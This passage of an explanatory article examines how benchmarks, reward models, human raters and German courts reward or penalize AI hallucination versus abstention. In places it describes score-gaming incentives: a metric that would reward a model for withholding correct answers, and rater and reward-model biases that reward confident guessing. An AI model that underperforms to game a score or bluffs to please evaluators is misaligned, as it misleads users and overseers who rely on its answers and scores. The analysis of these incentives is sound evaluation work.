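| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | If the guess is right | If it is wrong | Chance needed to gain |
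|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (at launch) | 16 | 22 | 62 | +0.08 | −0.06 | 41% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 52 | 6 | +0.02 | −0.09 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | −0.04 | −0.24 | no chance is enough |

In general, a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above 1/(1 + 2u − r), where u is the share of questions the model doesn't get right and r is its hallucination rate. The same formula holds for version 4.1, because it also gave accuracy twice the weight of non-hallucination. The threshold is never below one third, so blind guessing about birthdays or dissertation titles always lowers the expected score.

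The last row of the table shows a flaw in the formula. Fable 5.2 has 12 errors among the 21 questions it doesn't get right, or 57%. If it correctly answered one of the questions it declined, it would have 12 errors among 20, or 60%. It would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose 0.14 for hallucination. The effect is tiny, but a developer who optimized for this score would have the model withhold correct answers. A model that declined every question would also get 5 points, the same as one that answered everything and got half of it right. Net score has neither problem to the same degree, since a right answer always raises it and a model that only abstains gets zero.

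The hallucination rate is also easy to misreport. The article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it as wrong answers divided by all answers. That definition can't be right, because Gemini 3 Pro, with 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%, would then have given 54 right and 88 wrong answers to every hundred questions.

Even so, the weights are large enough to matter commercially. The hallucination rate fell from 89% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 35% for GPT-6.1 Terra, which accounts for about 2.7 index points at the newer weights. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were one point apart on the whole index in June 2026.

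Most of the other 85% of the index gives no credit for abstaining. On HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam with a weight of 10%, models must give a confidence score with each answer, but only correct answers count. Suppose a model with GPT-5.6 Terra's results skipped 10 more questions in every hundred on both HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, and had a 20% chance of getting each one right. Its index score would lose 0.2 points from HLE-Diamond and gain about 0.6 from AA-Omniscience. The index as a whole therefore now rewards caution on factual questions for a model that guesses this much.

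### Penalties outside trivia

When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience, they argued for penalizing wrong answers but made an exception for work such as coding new features, where they thought an attempt that might fail can still be useful. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it doesn't work.

Legal work has no such test, so Artificial Analysis has changed how it scores its legal benchmark. The benchmark uses 120 private tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company. In each task, an agent reads case documents and writes a memo or similar work, which judges check against a list of criteria, typically 55. Artificial Analysis originally reported the share of tasks that met every criterion as its main score. In version 1.1, a task also scores zero if the agent's work contains a "material" hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point.

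One model searches the document for claims that contradict the case file or have no basis in it, and another tries to refute each alleged error. Neither model checks citations to case law, so the test doesn't cover invented precedents, the best-known legal hallucination.

These are some of the results in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*:

| | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
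|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria of the four, but its score was less than half that of OpenAI's Astra for Law. GPT-6 Astra had as few hallucinations as Astra for Law, but it missed more criteria and scored slightly lower than Muse Spark.

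This scoring discourages unnecessary claims more than it encourages abstention. If a criterion requires a fact the model is unsure of, leaving it out fails the criterion and earns nothing on the main score, while a guess might pass. An agent that abandons the task also gets zero. Artificial Analysis publishes a secondary score that forgives one or two missed criteria, and on that score admitting a gap can be better than inventing a fact.

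A few other benchmarks have similar rules. AutomationBench-AA, which makes up 5% of the index, gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a rule while operating business software. A test on medical records requires answers to be complete and not contradict the record. Penalties are therefore more common than open rubrics, which even AA-Omniscience doesn't use.

### How people respond to doubt

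Experiments suggest that people rely less on hedged answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, a 2024 study, Sunnie Kim, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right, but they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

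The same result shows the commercial problem. The hedges made people's answers better and their opinion of the product worse.

When language models don't hedge, people tend to trust them too much. In a 2025 study, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that users overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers. Longer explanations increased users' confidence even when they didn't make the answers more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's own confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the answers' accuracy. *New sources of inaccuracy* suggests that people may trust AI output partly because they treat it as if it came from a traditional information source.

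These preferences can enter a model through post-training. Developers often have people compare two replies, train a reward model to predict which one people will prefer, and then use its scores in reinforcement learning. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found in data sets of such comparisons that people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Jixuan Leng and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to replies with high stated confidence, regardless of the answer's quality.

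Even evaluators with no dislike of hedging can encourage guessing if they miss errors. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 point to an answer that seems right, 0 to one that is visibly wrong and 0.5 to "I don't know". If the evaluator catches a share c of errors, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

1 − c(1 − p)

If an evaluator catches every error, answering beats abstaining only when p, the model's chance of being right, is above 50%. If the evaluator catches only half of the errors, answering is better for any p above zero, because even an answer that is sure to be wrong earns 0.5 on average, the same as abstaining. Rewards checked against known answers or documents, as in the training experiments, avoid this problem if the checking is good.

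Lawyers seem to judge differently. In Harvey's studies, when legal experts compared two otherwise comprehensive documents, hallucinations were a primary factor in which one they preferred. Artificial Analysis gives no figures for this, but the finding fits the other evidence, since experts can recognize errors and may be held responsible for them.

### Whether a cautious chatbot could keep its users

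Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that OpenAI's proposed remedy would ruin ChatGPT as a consumer product. If ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, Xing wrote, users accustomed to confident answers would soon leave. In an air-quality project, Xing had seen people engage less with displays that flagged uncertain readings. Estimating uncertainty also takes extra computation, which is expensive for a service with millions of daily queries. Xing expected the economics to differ in areas such as finance and medical diagnosis, where a mistake can cost more than the computation.

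Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, told Axios in *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) that chatbots could report their confidence, but that companies have no real incentive to make them do it because accuracy costs money and being helpful drives adoption.

The 30% figure is the weakest part of Xing's argument. A model may abstain on half of a set of obscure factual questions, but many people ask chatbots to edit a letter or explain an idea, and these requests rarely require a model to abstain. A chatbot can also look up a doubtful fact if it has web access, or give a hedged best guess if it doesn't.

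Estimating uncertainty need not be expensive, since a model trained like the one by Damani and colleagues states its confidence along with its answer. Developers can avoid annoying users by having the model search instead of abstaining, but searching costs more.

Xing's prediction about users is harder to dismiss. Users notice an unhelpful reply immediately but may discover a false date weeks later or never. People who would choose the more honest chatbot if they knew about every error might still return more often to the one that guesses. OpenAI and Google have released models that abstain much more than their predecessors, which shows that they consider the risk acceptable, but not how users reacted. A company could find out by randomly assigning users to versions that abstain at different rates and comparing how many still use them months later.

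### Who pays for a false answer

The Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for its models, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Accuracy scoring contradicts this ranking because it treats the last three as equal. But the ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. It is consistent with a penalty of 0.1 points, which under the threshold rule means answering when confidence is above 9%, and with a penalty of 9 points, which means answering when confidence is above 90%.

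Courts have begun to penalize some errors, initially by fining users. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Axios reported that legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed more than 30 decisions involving AI hallucinations in May 2025. Consultants can also lose money. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes how Deloitte Australia partly refunded a government review priced at about AU$440,000 because it contained invented academic references.

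Such cases put pressure on developers only indirectly, through customers who demand more reliable models. A ruling against Google in May 2026 put pressure on a developer more directly. Two related Munich publishers complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays above its search results. When someone searched for one of their names together with the German word for "scam", the overview linked them to dubious companies and described them as luring customers into subscription traps. The publishers had no connection with those companies.

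LG München I (2026), the regional court, treated the overviews as Google's own content and held the company directly liable, without the protection that European law gives to search engines and hosting services. It rejected Google's argument that it was only displaying other people's information and so was liable only if it failed to act after learning of an obvious violation. The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

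Google also argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the overview read as a self-contained statement and gave no sign of being unreliable (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Google said it would appeal, and the ruling wasn't final when Connor reported it in June.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the court didn't extend search engines' usual protection to AI summaries because people need search engines to find anything on the internet, but don't need a summary on top of the links. By the same reasoning, Google loses little by abstaining, because a user who gets no overview still has the search results.

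The order forbids Google from claiming that one of the publishers runs scams, or even that there are indications of it, so hedging may not be enough to comply. An answer that accurately expressed a model's 30% confidence in the accusation could still break the order. The safe choice is to leave out damaging claims about real people and companies when they are in doubt.

Vetrugno lists three similar German decisions. A Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication in September 2025, and courts in Frankfurt and Hamm relied on competition law. The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could confirm or reverse the trend. Vetrugno expects the principle to reach any company that deals with the public through a generative system. That may be too broad. These laws also give no remedy to a user who gets the wrong opening date for a bridge, since the error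 harms no one's reputation.

### Where abstention pays

People and companies have the most reason to reward abstention when they both choose the model and bear the consequences of its errors. A law firm that may face sanctions has good reason to prefer Astra for Law to Muse Spark, and a search company loses little by dropping a risky summary. Businesses already buy protection separately. Axios reported that Amazon sells a filter that, according to the company, blocks over 75% of hallucinated responses. Abstention only adds a step in systems that pass hard questions to other tools, and Jackson and colleagues say models that know little but recognize their limits may suit such systems.

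Guessing still has an advantage over abstaining in two settings. In programming and formal mathematics, software can often reject a wrong attempt before it does harm, so trying at low confidence is sensible and penalizing wrong attempts would be counterproductive. In casual conversation, guessing is rewarded because nobody checks the answer. Leaderboards and courts have so far changed the incentives there only for obscure facts and damaging claims, and a company that wants its chatbot to admit ignorance about anything else risks losing some users to a competitor that guesses.
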